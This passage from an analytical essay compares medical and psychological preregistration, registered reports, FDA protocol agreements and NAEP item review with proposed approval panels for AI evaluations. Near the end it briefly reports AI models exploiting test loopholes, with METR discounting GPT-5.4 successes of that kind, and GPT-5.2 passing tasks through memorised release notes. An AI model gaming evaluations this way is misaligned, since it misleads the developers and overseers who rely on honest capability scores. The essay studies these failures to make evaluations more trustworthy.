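In a companion paper, also titled *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analysed replies from 20 teams of trial researchers. Some teams argued that they could settle their outcomes after a trial had begun, as long as they had not yet seen which patients received which treatment. This argument has some merit, because people who have not seen the results cannot pick outcomes to fit them. But readers can judge such a change only if the paper mentions it, and these papers did not.

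One team testing drugs for high blood pressure registered different outcomes in February and July 2015. Neither set matched the trial's June 2015 protocol. When there are several "prespecified" plans, authors can point to whichever one agrees with what they published. An AI developer could do the same if its registry entry, internal test plan and safety policy named different tests, unless it had said in advance which document was binding.

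The COMPare figures are more than ten years old and come from a few journals, so they may not describe current practice. They do show that registration depends heavily on someone checking the published report against the plan. The journals had professional editors and had publicly committed to the rules, but they still published reports of prominent trials with these discrepancies.

### Studies that found no drop in positive results

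If registration curbs selective reporting, registered studies should produce fewer positive results than unregistered ones. Two comparisons did not find this.

Rasmussen and colleagues collected 137 published reports of trials of new cancer drugs, 54 of them from trials registered before the year of publication. The reports from registered trials were just as likely as the others to favour the new drug. After the researchers adjusted for differences in design and funding, the odds of a favourable result were 1.29 times as high for registered trials (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 3.08), so registration could have cut the odds by almost half or tripled them. The study had a good chance of detecting a fall in the share of favourable reports from 75% to 50%, but not a modest fall.

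As in the heart trials, a "registered" trial had not necessarily been registered before it began. Rasmussen and colleagues repeated the analysis with stricter and looser definitions, including one that required registration at least two years before publication. They concluded that registration alone, with no duty to report full results, did not appear to reduce the bias towards new drugs. At the time, a sponsor could register a trial and never publish an unfavourable result.

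Psychology researchers call this practice preregistration. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 others on similar topics from the same years. Positive results made up 69% of results in the preregistered studies and 68% in the others. Effects were somewhat smaller in the preregistered studies, at 0.29 against 0.36 on a correlation scale, but the difference was not statistically significant.

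Preregistered studies had larger samples than studies that were not preregistered, with a median of 216 participants compared with 116. They were also more likely to include an advance calculation of how many participants they needed (55% against 23%). Writing a plan may improve a study's design even if it does not stop selective reporting, but more careful researchers may also be more likely to preregister.

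The way van den Akker and colleagues counted results could have hidden a real difference between preregistered and other studies. In the preregistered studies, they counted only the hypotheses for which they could find a result in the paper. If researchers had registered five hypotheses and reported only the three that worked, the missing two would not have lowered the share of positive results. In the other studies, van den Akker and colleagues counted nearly every statistical result, including minor ones that researchers had little reason to make look positive. These rules may have raised the share of positive results in the preregistered studies and lowered it in the others.

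Earlier comparisons in psychology had found positive results less often in preregistered publications than in others. Schäfer and Schwarz reported rates of 64% and 79%, and Toth and colleagues reported 48% and 66%. Both comparisons included some registered reports, a format in which a journal reviews the plan before researchers collect the data. Van den Akker and colleagues excluded registered reports to measure the effect of preregistration by itself. Outside review may therefore account for some of the gap in the earlier work, but the studies also selected and counted results differently.

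These studies show that registration does not reliably make published results less flattering when nobody has to approve the plan, check the paper or publish unfavorable results. They do not show that registration is useless.

### Registration plans for AI evaluations

Researchers have begun to adapt registration to AI. Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval v1.0*, set out a protocol with six phases:

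1. **Goals.** The evaluator states what the evaluation is for and what would count as success.
2. **Design.** The evaluator chooses the test methods, justifies them, and specifies how to analyse the data.
3. **Project plan.** The evaluator circulates a draft for comments, then deposits the final version in a repository that records the date.
4. **Data collection.** The evaluator checks the set-up with pilot tests before running the full evaluation.
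5. **Analysis.** The evaluator explores the data, carries out the planned analysis and tests its assumptions.
6. **Conclusions.** The evaluator writes the final report and explains every departure from the registered plan.

Colleagues and the public can comment on the plan, but the evaluator does not need their consent. The protocol also allows changes after registration. In phase 4, the evaluator may learn from pilot tests which items a model fails and then adjust the set-up. In phase 5, the evaluator may adjust the analysis after a first look at the data. Carro and colleagues require a record of such changes, but readers would have to work through it to tell corrections from changes that suit the evaluator. The COMPare findings suggest that many editors would not do this for them.

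PREP-Eval comes with six worked examples by its own authors, including an attempt to find prompts that make GPT-3 produce false statements and a test of a customer service agent. The examples show how to fill in the protocol, but they are not evidence that anyone else has adopted it or that it changes what evaluators publish.

STREAM, the reporting standard from McCaslin and colleagues, applies to AI developers' reports on chemical and biological risks. One item on its checklist calls for a report to state what results would have shown its conclusions to be wrong (the "falsification" conditions) and whether the developer registered these conditions in advance. For example, a developer might write before testing that it will stop calling a model low-risk if the model outscores the average virologist at fixing failed laboratory procedures.

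This would restrict how developers interpret results, but not which tests they choose. A developer could register a demanding threshold for a test it expected the model to fail. McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM assesses the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the evaluation. The checklist also asks for disclosure rather than registration, so a developer could answer that part of the question by admitting it had registered nothing.

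Some researchers already register AI studies voluntarily. Examples include the study with 147 logged amendments and the protocol deposited in March 2026 for models not yet released. It is unclear whether any leading developer has registered a full set of pre-release tests before running them. Neither PREP-Eval nor STREAM is backed by legal penalties like the FDA's fines.

### Running the test first and registering it afterwards

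Registration is easier to abuse in AI than in medicine. A developer could run an AI evaluation overnight, look at the scores, and register the plan the next morning as if the test were new. A sponsor would find it very hard to do this with a large drug trial, because running one in secret would mean hiding patients, hospitals and often years of follow-up.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) examines this problem for experiments that treat AI models like participants in a psychology study. To show how much the choices matter, Vaccaro tested models for anchoring, the tendency for an initial number to pull later estimates towards it. The experiment covered 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other settings. Depending on the combination, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. A researcher could pick three models with matching results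 and present them as confirmation of almost any of these conclusions.

Some economists, including Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, see little benefit in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. They argue that expense discourages researchers from trying endless variations in studies with human participants, but not in AI experiments. Vaccaro concludes instead that researchers need some other restraint because trying variations is so cheap. Others argue that researchers should publish their code instead, so that anyone can rerun the experiment. Vaccaro answers that publishing the code lets others reproduce the version that worked but doesn't reveal the versions that the researcher tried and dropped.

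Vaccaro's template requires researchers to give the exact model version, the full prompts, the limits on computing and retries, and the rules for handling refusals. They must also say how many prompts and models they tried during development, and confirm that they have not started collecting data. If they plan to adapt the experiment as they go, they must write down the rule for doing so beforehand, such as "switch to harder questions if the model gets more than 90% right in a pilot."

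These requirements make cheating riskier, because a false statement is worse than a vague one and may be exposed by leaked logs or former staff. But Vaccaro accepts that dishonest researchers can still lie. Vaccaro proposes the template but does not test whether it changes what researchers report.

Independent researchers can avoid the problem by registering a plan for models that do not exist yet, as one team did with its March 2026 protocol. A developer cannot offer the same assurance about its own model, because it may have had the model for months before the public hears of it. The date on its plan proves when it filed the plan, but not whether it had already run the tests. Outsiders could be more confident that it had not if someone else kept the test items from the developer until it filed the plan.

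## Outside approval before the data exist

Some scientific journals go beyond requiring a dated plan and have reviewers judge a study before the researchers collect any data. If the reviewers approve it, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results. This format, called a registered report, is one of the closest parallels in science to an AI approval panel. Three psychology and neuroscience journals introduced it in 2013. About eight years later, 295 journals offered it, according to *The past, present and future of Registered Reports* (Chambers and Tzavella, 2022). Chambers helped propose the format and edits registered reports at several journals.

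### How a registered report works

A registered report goes through five steps:

1. The researchers submit their question, hypotheses, methods and analysis plan. Reviewers can ask for changes to any of these, and the journal can reject a plan because it is weak or because the question is unimportant.
2. If the reviewers are satisfied, the journal grants "in principle acceptance". This commits it to publishing the paper whether or not the data support the hypotheses, as long as the researchers follow the plan and interpret the results fairly. The researchers then usually deposit the approved plan in a repository.
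3. The researchers collect and analyse the data.
4. The reviewers, or new ones, check the finished paper against the plan. They cannot reopen the argument about the hypotheses or methods, and the editor cannot reject the paper because of its results.
5. The journal publishes the paper. It can include analyses that the researchers thought of later, but they must label them as such.

Peer Community in Registered Reports, a service that reviews study plans independently of any journal, publishes a record of each approval. For a study of how people associate numbers with left and right, the service accepted the third version of the plan. The record certifies that none of the data existed yet and that the reviewers had declared no conflicts of interest with the researchers. A panel that approves AI evaluation tasks could publish a similar record, though it could not be as sure that no results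 existed.

The journal's promise has conditions, which can include checks on the data that the researchers and reviewers agree on in the first review. One such check is a very easy task that any attentive participant should manage. *Registered Reports Guidelines*, a publisher's instructions, tells reviewers to confirm in the second round that the data passed. The checks must be independent of the main hypotheses, so the journal can use them to reject a botched experiment but not an unwelcome result. An AI panel could similarly require an older model to reproduce its known score before a new model's scores count, so that low scores caused by a broken test harness aren't taken as evidence that the new model is harmless.

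Rejections in the second round are very rare. Chambers and Tzavella report that there had been none at the three journals where Chambers edits registered reports. That may mean that the first review catches most problems, or that the second is lenient. If a reviewer notices a flaw in the design only after the data are in, the researchers usually discuss it in the paper. The journal goes further only in the rare cases when the editor, reviewers and researchers agree that someone made a severe error.

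### Review and guaranteed publication

In a registered report, outside review limits researchers' freedom to choose a convenient measure or a weak test. Guaranteed publication also removes much of their reason to want one, because they get a paper whatever the results. Without that guarantee, unwelcome results often go unpublished. Baldwin and Larsson (2024), in *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research*, cite a study in which 98% of antidepressant trials with positive results were published, compared with 48% of those with negative results.

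An AI panel could review tasks, but it could not offer guaranteed publication as a reward, because an AI company, unlike a researcher, doesn't need a journal and can publish its scores on its own website whenever it likes. The company's reward also depends on the score. An unwelcome score can reduce its sales or delay a release, whereas a psychologist whose hypothesis fails still has a published paper. A panel could ensure that the result comes out by having the evaluator publish it, but the company would still have a motive to influence the score by any route the panel left open.

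The table compares the main arrangements on these two points.

| Arrangement | Do outsiders review the plan before the data exist? | Is publication guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | No | No, unless the law requires it |
| Published protocol | Usually | No |
| Results-blind review | No. The researchers already have the results, but the reviewers do not see them | Yes, if the reviewers approve |
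| Registered report | Yes | Yes, if the researchers follow the plan |
| AI approval panel | Yes | Only if a contract or law requires it, or the evaluator controls publication |

*Practical routes to preregistration* (Binney, Smith and colleagues, 2025) rates registration "low" for controlling bias by researchers, published protocols "mid" and registered reports "high". For controlling publication bias, it rates both registration and published protocols "low", because a journal that has published a plan need not publish the results. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but they suggest that a panel would do little to control publication bias if it reviewed tests and left publication to the developer.

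Results-blind review has the same weakness as a panel that chooses among tests the developer has already run in private. The researchers know their results when they submit the plan, so they can leave out whatever did not work without the reviewers ever knowing.

### How often registered reports find what they expected

Registered reports produce far fewer positive results than ordinary papers. In the best-known comparison, Scheel and colleagues looked at the first hypothesis in 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary psychology papers. The hypothesis failed in 56% of the registered reports and 4% of the ordinary papers, as Chambers and Tzavella recount.

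Scheel and colleagues' two groups of papers came mostly from different journals, so differences between the journals could explain part of the gap. To address this, O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, matched each of 170 registered reports to two ordinary papers from the same journal and period. O'Mahony also counted every hypothesis in a paper, not just the first, since researchers may put supported hypotheses first in ordinary papers. Excluding papers with no identifiable hypothesis left 140 registered reports and 241 ordinary papers. On average, the results fully or partly supported 46% of the hypotheses in a registered report and 78% of those in an ordinary paper. This gap was smaller than the one Scheel and colleagues found, but still large.

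Two other comparisons come from parapsychology, the study of alleged psychic abilities. The *European Journal of Parapsychology* began reviewing study plans in advance in 1976, decades before mainstream psychology did, because its editors wanted to avoid burying negative results. Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019), in *Registered reports*, examined 60 of the papers it published up to 1993, without knowing which ones the journal had accepted in advance. In the 25 papers accepted in advance, 8.4% of the statistical tests were significant (11 of 131), compared with 28.4% in the other 35 (66 of 232).

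*Study preregistration* (2026) concerns the University of Edinburgh's registry for parapsychology studies. In registered studies with posted results, 16 of 100 hypotheses were statistically significant, compared with 95 of 204 in unregistered studies.

| Comparison | What the researchers counted | Approved or registered in advance | Ordinary papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues | First hypotheses that the data supported | 44% | 96% |
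| O'Mahony | Average share of hypotheses fully or partly supported | 46% | 78% |
| Wiseman and colleagues | Significant tests | 8.4% | 28.4% |
| *Study preregistration* | Significant hypotheses | 16% | 46.6% |

The Edinburgh registry reviewed every entry and made it permanently public, but did not promise anyone a published paper. Even so, the rate of significant results among registered studies was about a third of the rate among the others, much the same ratio as at the parapsychology journal. Review and permanent publicity may therefore lower the rate substantially without guaranteed publication, which would be encouraging for an AI panel. The evidence is thin, though, because researchers chose whether to register, and 15 of the registry's 53 confirmatory studies (those that set out to test a specific hypothesis) had posted no results.

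### Whether researchers save their doubtful ideas for the format

Registered reports may find fewer positive results because researchers use them for ideas that are likely to fail. Testing such an idea is less risky when a journal will publish the paper whatever the result. Researchers also like the format for replications, in which they repeat an earlier study, often because they doubt it. If these choices were the whole explanation, outside approval would be attracting riskier studies without reducing bias.

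Replications explain little of the gap in positive results between registered reports and ordinary papers. O'Mahony notes that between 43% and 50% of the registered reports in Scheel and colleagues' data had a positive result, depending on whether the count included replications. Even the higher figure is about half the rate in ordinary papers.

Cautious hypotheses alone cannot explain the 96% share of positive results in ordinary papers. A study's power is its chance of detecting an effect that exists. If a share t of the hypotheses is true, and every study has 90% power and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect, the expected share of positive results is 0.9t + 0.05(1 − t). Even if every hypothesis were true, that would be only 90%, and most psychology studies have much less power than this assumes. Some researchers must have left out failures, changed their hypotheses afterwards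 or adjusted their analyses until something worked, or else journals must have rejected the failures.

The same calculation makes the rival explanation more plausible for O'Mahony's figures. Positive rates of 78% in ordinary papers and 46% in registered reports would arise without any bias if about 86% and 48% of their hypotheses, respectively, were true. That would be a big difference in boldness between researchers publishing in the same journals at the same time, but it is possible, so riskier hypotheses could account for a substantial part of the gap.

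Parapsychology provides a better test, because if psychic abilities do not exist, no hypothesis about them is safer than another. Researchers should then get significant results about 5% of the time by chance in either format. The rate for papers accepted in advance at the parapsychology journal was close to that, at 8.4% (95% confidence interval 4.0% to 16.8%). The other papers had more than five times as many significant results as chance would produce, and differences in how risky the hypotheses were cannot explain that. Wiseman and colleagues also found no sign that the topic or date of the experiments explained the difference. But the researchers who submitted plans may have been more careful, and better experiments would have produced fewer false positives under any format. The journal did not keep the original plans, so nobody can check whether the researchers followed them.

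Registered reports seem to be better studies, but this could also be because more careful researchers choose the format. In *Initial evidence of research quality of registered reports*, Soderberg, Errington and colleagues recruited 353 researchers to rate 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers on 19 criteria. Each reviewer read a study's introduction and methods and rated them before seeing the results. The team hid some, but not all, of the signs of a paper's format. On a scale of differences from −4 to +4, registered reports scored 0.99 points higher for the rigour of their methods and 0.66 higher for overall quality. They scored 0.13 points higher for novelty, which was too small a difference to distinguish from zero.

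About half of the comparison papers had the same lead authors as the registered reports, which makes it less likely that the gap only reflects who chooses the format. The same scientist may still save more careful projects for registered reports. Several of the researchers who made the comparison worked at the Center for Open Science, which promotes the format. One of their lead authors noted in the center's announcement of the findings, *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021), that nobody had randomly assigned the studies to a format.

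Records from *Cortex*, one of the first journals to offer registered reports, show that the format attracts some kinds of research and deters others. Binney and colleagues found that nearly half of the ordinary papers the journal accepted in 2022 studied people with a brain injury or a similar condition, compared with only one of the 62 registered reports it accepted between 2018 and 2022. Such patients are hard to recruit and to test on a fixed schedule, so researchers avoid committing to an exact plan. An AI panel could similarly attract multiple-choice questions, which are easy to specify in advance, and deter long tasks in realistic computer systems, which are harder to specify but may reveal more about what a model can do.

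A randomised trial would settle much of this, but such trials are scarce. The 2025 review *Open science interventions to improve reproducibility and replicability of research* found 105 studies of measures meant to make research more reliable, only five of them randomised experiments. The Center for Open Science is now recruiting journals for randomised trials of a related format (*The Registered Revisions Project*), in which reviewers who ask for new data approve the plan for collecting them before anyone sees the results. SIPS's *Characterizing Research on the Uptake, Impacts, and Process of Registered Reports*, a review of research on registered reports in psychology presented in June 2026, described the evidence as "limited" and added that the benefits may depend on how well the reviewers do their job.

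It is reasonable to think that outside approval reduces bias, but this is unproven. Risky hypotheses can't easily explain the parapsychology results, and ordinary psychology papers report positive results implausibly often. It is unknown how much of the improvement comes from the approval itself and how much from the people who seek it.

### Plans that researchers did not or could not follow

Approval does not guarantee that a plan will work. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers, and each needed an approved plan before laboratory work could begin. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) reports that the project published approved plans for 87 experiments and completed 50 of them. Once work started, 67% of the reviewed plans needed changes, and the teams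 could make only 41% of those changes.

These plans had passed expert review, and the researchers had no stake in a particular result, since the reviewers of the final papers had instructions to ignore whether a replication succeeded. The problems were practical. For example, none of the original papers described its experiments in enough detail for someone else to repeat them. The cancer project suggests that expert review of a plan is a poor substitute for a trial run. AI tests are easier to rehearse than experiments on mice, and a panel could have someone try every item on an older model before approving it.

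Researchers also depart from plans without explaining why. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* reports that Clayson and colleagues found 385 registered studies that used electroencephalography, which records electrical activity in the brain. Of these, 92 had led to published papers, but only 15 fully followed their plans. On average, the papers matched 60% of what the researchers had registered. Clayson blamed a shortage of time more than bad faith, and did not know how often the changes affected the results.

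That figure covers ordinary registrations as well as registered reports, so it does not show how well the second review works. In principle, registered reports should do better, because someone is assigned to compare the paper with the plan. But readers have not always been able to make that comparison themselves. A 2018 survey of 70 journals offering the format found that only half required researchers to make the approved plan public. A later count by Chambers and Tzavella found that 87% of the 213 journals with published policies required this.

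A public plan is not much use if it is vague. O'Mahony could not identify any hypothesis in 30 of the 170 registered reports. In the rest, 69% of the hypotheses were clearly stated, about the same as in ordinary papers (68%). This is surprising because checking the hypotheses is one of the reviewers' main jobs. The comparison may have favored ordinary papers, since it is easy to write a clear hypothesis when you already know the answer. Still, reviewers evidently approved many plans that left room for interpretation. An AI evaluation panel would make the same mistake if it approved a set of tests without saying which score on each would count as dangerous.

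The first review also typically delays the start of research by several months. If an ethics committee must approve the same plan, the researchers may have to clear each body's changes with the other. A panel that approves AI evaluation tasks could avoid delaying a model's release only by approving the tasks months ahead.

### When a regulator agrees to a trial's design

The FDA has its own form of prior approval, called a Special Protocol Assessment, which Congress created in the same 1997 law that called for a national trial registry. Before starting a trial meant to provide the main evidence for a drug, a company can send the FDA its protocol with specific questions about the design, such as the primary outcome, the number of patients or the statistical analysis. The FDA aims to reply within 45 days. If the two sides agree, they put the agreement in writing. Otherwise, the company can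 revise the protocol and try again, or run the trial anyway at its own risk.

Once the trial has begun, the agreement binds both the FDA and the company, though they can change it together in writing. The FDA can withdraw on its own only if it identifies, after the trial has started, a substantial scientific issue essential to judging whether the drug is safe or effective. The agreement can also lapse if the company does not follow the protocol. Even if the company does follow it, the FDA can still refuse to approve the drug after seeing the data, because it has accepted only the design of the trial.

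*Efficacy and Safety of High-Specific-Activity 131I-MIBG Therapy in Patients with Advanced Pheochromocytoma* (Pryma, Chin and colleagues, 2019) describes one such trial, which tested a radioactive drug for rare tumours that release hormones and raise blood pressure. The disease is so rare that a randomised trial measuring survival was practically impossible. At the FDA's request, the primary outcome was instead the share of patients who could cut their blood pressure medication by at least half for at least six months. The trial would succeed if the 95% confidence interval for that share lay entirely above 10%.

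It did succeed. Of the 68 patients who received a full treatment dose, 17 (25%) met the target, with a confidence interval of 16% to 37%. Pryma and colleagues also reported two higher figures. Counting reductions of any length gave 49%, and tumours shrank or stopped growing in 92% of the 64 patients whose tumours they could assess. Because the agreement had set the target in advance, the researchers could not make either of these the measure of success after seeing the data.

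The trial had weaknesses that the agreement did not fix. It had no comparison group, and a reduction in medication does not show that patients live longer. One successful trial also cannot show that these agreements improve trials in general. That would require a comparison with similar trials that had no agreement, and even that comparison could be biased, because companies that seek an agreement may be better prepared to begin with.

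The arrangement does suggest a way for an AI panel to replace the missing reward. Drug companies seek these agreements because they want assurance that the regulator will not object to a trial's design after they have spent years running the trial. An AI developer might accept a panel's choice of tests for the same reason, if a regulator or a large customer promised to treat those tests as sufficient evidence on a particular question. The promise would motivate the developer only to the extent that the developer trusted the regulator or customer to keep it.

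### The agreement that the FDA withdrew

The drug company Amarin found that this confidence has limits. It had a Special Protocol Assessment for ANCHOR, a trial of its purified fish-oil drug Vascepa. The patients were taking statins to lower their cholesterol but still had high levels of triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. The agreed primary outcome was the change in triglycerides. Doctors hoped that lowering triglycerides would prevent heart attacks, but ANCHOR was too small and too short to test this.

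In 2011, Amarin announced that the trial had met its goal. But by 2013, large trials of other drugs that lower triglycerides had failed to show that adding them to statins prevented heart attacks and strokes. That October, a committee of outside advisers voted 9 to 2 against approving Vascepa for these patients before a larger trial had finished. The FDA rescinded the agreement later that month, arguing that the new evidence had undermined the link between triglycerides and heart disease on which the agreement was based. Amarin appealed within the agency and lost.

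From Amarin's point of view, the FDA had accepted an outcome and then, after Amarin achieved it, decided that it was not enough. But the FDA withdrew the agreement because of evidence about other companies' drugs, not because of ANCHOR's results. Keeping the agreement would have meant approving a drug based on a measure that the FDA no longer trusted.

The larger trial, REDUCE-IT, tracked heart attacks, strokes, deaths from heart disease and similar events in 8,179 patients. Results published in 2018 showed that 17.2% of patients on Vascepa had such an event, compared with 22.0% of those on a placebo. The FDA approved the drug for reducing these risks in December 2019. This does not prove that the FDA was wrong to withdraw, because the benefit did not appear to depend on how far patients' triglycerides fell, so the drug may work in some other way. Critics have also argued that the mineral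 oil in the placebo harmed the comparison group and made the drug look better than it is.

An AI panel would face the same problem if it approved a set of biology questions as a measure of danger, a model scored low on them, and research on other models then showed that such scores are a poor guide to whether a model can help a novice in a laboratory. The panel would have good reason to stop relying on the questions, though the developer could fairly complain. The FDA's rule partly addresses this by requiring a scientific reason that is central to the decision. A panel could go further and accept only evidence that does not come from the score of the model under test. It could also ask people who have not seen that score to decide whether the evidence is strong enough. Neither rule would have protected Amarin, but both would make it harder to drop a test simply because someone disliked the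 result.

### Fixing the outcomes for a whole field

Medicine has an alternative that takes less work than approving trials one at a time. A core outcome set is a short list of outcomes that every trial for a disease should measure and report. Patients, doctors and researchers usually agree on the list through rounds of surveys and meetings. Trials can measure other outcomes too, but readers know which results to expect from every trial and can compare treatments. Nobody can have chosen the list to suit a particular drug, because it applies to every drug for the disease.

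Rheumatoid arthritis has one of the oldest sets, dating from the early 1990s. It includes counts of tender and swollen joints, pain, disability and a blood test for inflammation. Use of these sets is voluntary and varies widely. Around four in five recent rheumatoid arthritis trials have measured the full set, but hardly any gout trials have measured the full set for gout. Drug regulators recommended the arthritis measures in their own guidance, which probably helped, because researchers can easily ignore a list that nobody with power over them asks for.

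A core set for AI would name the tests that every developer must report for every major model, so developers could no longer drop a benchmark for one release and bring it back for the next. Medical core sets can be public because publishing them doesn't change how a drug works. AI models can be trained on published test items, so a core set for AI could name the abilities to be tested and the scoring rules but would have to keep the items hidden.

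## How a panel decides whether a test item should count

A separate board must approve every question in the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of American school pupils in reading, mathematics and other subjects. Its approval process is a useful example for an AI panel, although AI evaluations raise a problem that school tests do not.

### How NAEP approves its questions

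The U.S. Code's *National Assessment Governing Board* section gives a 25-member board "final authority on the appropriateness of all assessment items". The board includes governors, teachers, parents and three testing experts. The National Center for Education Statistics, part of the Education Department, develops the questions, and the law makes the board independent of the department.

The process starts with a framework, which sets out what the test should cover and what share of the questions each topic and type of thinking should get. The National Assessment Governing Board's *Item Development and Review Policy Statement* (2002) then requires up to three reviews:

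1. The board examines every item before pupils try it in a pilot test.
2. After the pilot, it examines the items again, together with statistics such as the share of pupils who chose each answer or left the question blank.
3. For some tests, it also receives an "exceptions report" after a final field trial. This lists the items that the developers dropped, their reasons, and how well the remaining items match the framework.

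The board has 10 business days after each review to send its decisions in writing.

According to the National Center for Education Statistics' *Create the Assessment*, pilots show whether items are clear, how difficult they are and how long they take. The item writers draft the scoring guides, then finish them during the pilot, when they can add real pupils' answers as examples for each mark. The National Assessment Governing Board's *Official Summary of Quarterly Governing Board Meeting* (2026) for March gives a target of 36,000 pilot pupils in 1,100 schools, separate from the 455,000 pupils whose reading and mathematics scores would count.

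The National Assessment Governing Board's *Official Summary of Quarterly Governing Board Meeting* (2026) for May shows the first review in practice. A committee reported reviewing 338 science items. Members read items on a secure platform and sent in comments, then met in closed session for an hour and 45 minutes to agree on the changes they wanted.

NAEP reviews test items years in advance. The National Assessment Governing Board's *Assessment Development Committee Agenda* (2025) for May includes a review of reading items for 2028. An AI panel could not wait that long, because items that were hard when it approved them could soon be too easy. According to OpenAI, the leading models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

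### Following one item through review

Suppose the UK AI Security Institute submitted its "Petunia Task" to a panel. The task, which Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink describe in *Long-Form Tasks*, asks a model for laboratory instructions for making a petunia resistant to a pesticide without letting the new gene spread to other plants. A second model marks each answer ten times from 0 to 10, using a rubric written by experts, and reports the median. A score of 5 or more means the plan is feasible.

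The panel would need to know what a high score is supposed to prove. OpenAI distinguishes between claims about what a model can do at its best, how well its safeguards hold, and how it compares with other models. The Petunia Task supports only a limited claim about ability. Writing a plan involves no trial and error, and Pencharz and colleagues are unsure whether a good score means a model would be useful in a laboratory. The panel could accept the item as evidence that a model can plan an experiment, but not that it can help a novice complete one.

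The item also needs a place in a coverage plan, the equivalent of NAEP's framework. If the plan reserves a fifth of the items for experiment planning and that share is already filled, the panel should turn down even a good item on that topic. Without a plan, test writers may use whatever material is easiest to find. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 12.3% took their items only from readily accessible datasets. The paper gives the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that bans calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A high score is therefore poor evidence that a model can handle larger numbers.

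Next, the panel checks the answer. There are many ways to engineer a petunia, so the rubric has to cover every method that would work. If the experts forget a sound method, the marking model will give answers that use it a low score. Where an item has a single right answer, someone should work it out independently. Rerunning the program that produced the official answer is not enough, because the same error can affect both the answer and the check. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) traces this problem in tests of whether models apply written policies.

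Ambiguity is harder to spot. The petunia rubric requires the answer to name the vector, the piece of DNA that carries the new gene into the plant, but many answers mentioned only a generic one. This rule penalises good answers if a competent scientist would leave out the name, but if the choice of vector decides whether the experiment works, the rubric should state that a generic one is wrong. An item can also test an irrelevant skill by accident. The NAEP policy gives the example of a geometry question that depends on knowing the size of a basketball court. In AI tests, the irrelevant skill is often formatting. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of benchmarks required a specific output format, which can be difficult for models to produce.

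The panel then looks for ways to score well without doing the work. The institute's marking model, for example, was too lenient about the vector. Human experts applied the same rubric to a small sample of answers that the model had rated feasible and downgraded more than 70% of them. Other loopholes include files that contain the answer. When the evaluation group METR tested GPT-5.4, the model at first seemed able to complete tasks that take people about 13 hours. According to OpenAI, METR's estimate fell to about 6 hours after it excluded successes that came from exploiting the tests. A panel could ask someone to try to cheat on every item before approving it.

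The panel also searches public text for the item or its answer. Published laboratory methods do not disqualify the Petunia Task, since a real scientist would read them, and the institute ran some versions with web search or relevant papers supplied. Cruz and Aji describe an experiment in which other researchers wrote new problems to resemble GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems. Some models' accuracy was up to 13% lower on the new problems. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) notes that finding an item online does not prove that a particular model trained on it. But a panel with plenty of candidates can choose an unpublished item without needing proof.

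Finally, the panel accepts the item, rejects it or sends it back for revision. It records its reasons, any dissent, and whether anyone had seen results from the models under test. Accepted items are then sealed. A revised item needs another full review, because revisions can introduce new flaws. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* describes an experiment in which AI models rewrote questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. The share of questions with at least two flaws fell from 97% to 64–68%, but 56–68% of the revised questions had new flaws.

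### Faulty items that passed expert review

Expert review can miss serious faults. In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 coding tasks. The 500 tasks that remained became SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 of these tasks, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked the faults they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

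In 49 of the 82, the scoring tests required details that the instructions did not mention. One task asks for a change to a program that draws diagrams of code. Its tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name that is not in the instructions, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails. In another 26, the tests checked for extra features. For example, one task describes a single bug, but its tests come from a repair that fixed three.

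OpenAI audited only tasks that were difficult for o3, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the 500, and a model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so much of the remaining difficulty may have come from the tests rather than the programming.

Faulty items can also raise scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its reasoning showed that it had memorized details from the software's release notes, including a parameter that the tests required. The instructions did not clearly ask for that parameter, so the item rewarded prior exposure to the answer.

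A fault that affects every model equally will not change their ranking, but it can hide how far apart they are. If a share f of the items is faulty, and a model gets a share e of the sound items wrong and is marked wrong on a share g of the faulty ones, its measured error rate is (1 − f)e + fg. For example, two models might get 0.2% and 1.6% of the sound items wrong on a test in which 5% of the items are faulty. If both are marked wrong on every faulty item, their measured error rates are 5.2% and 6.5%, so an eightfold difference looks small. They would tie if the weaker model instead matched the faulty answer key on about a quarter of the faulty items.

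For *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues revised 15 popular benchmarks to reduce wrong reference answers and ambiguous questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B made the same number of errors on the original GSM8K. On the corrected version, GSM8K-Platinum, Llama made eight times as many errors as Claude, according to Cruz and Aji. Both models are now outdated, but faulty items can hide such differences on any test that the best models have nearly mastered, because those items then account for most of the models' recorded errors.

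Other audits have changed rankings too. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* mentions one that corrected questions and answers in a benchmark for writing database queries. In a study of 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, removing badly written questions changed the rankings more than removing questions at random. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* notes that the remaining questions may also have differed in content or difficulty, so bad writing may not explain the whole change.

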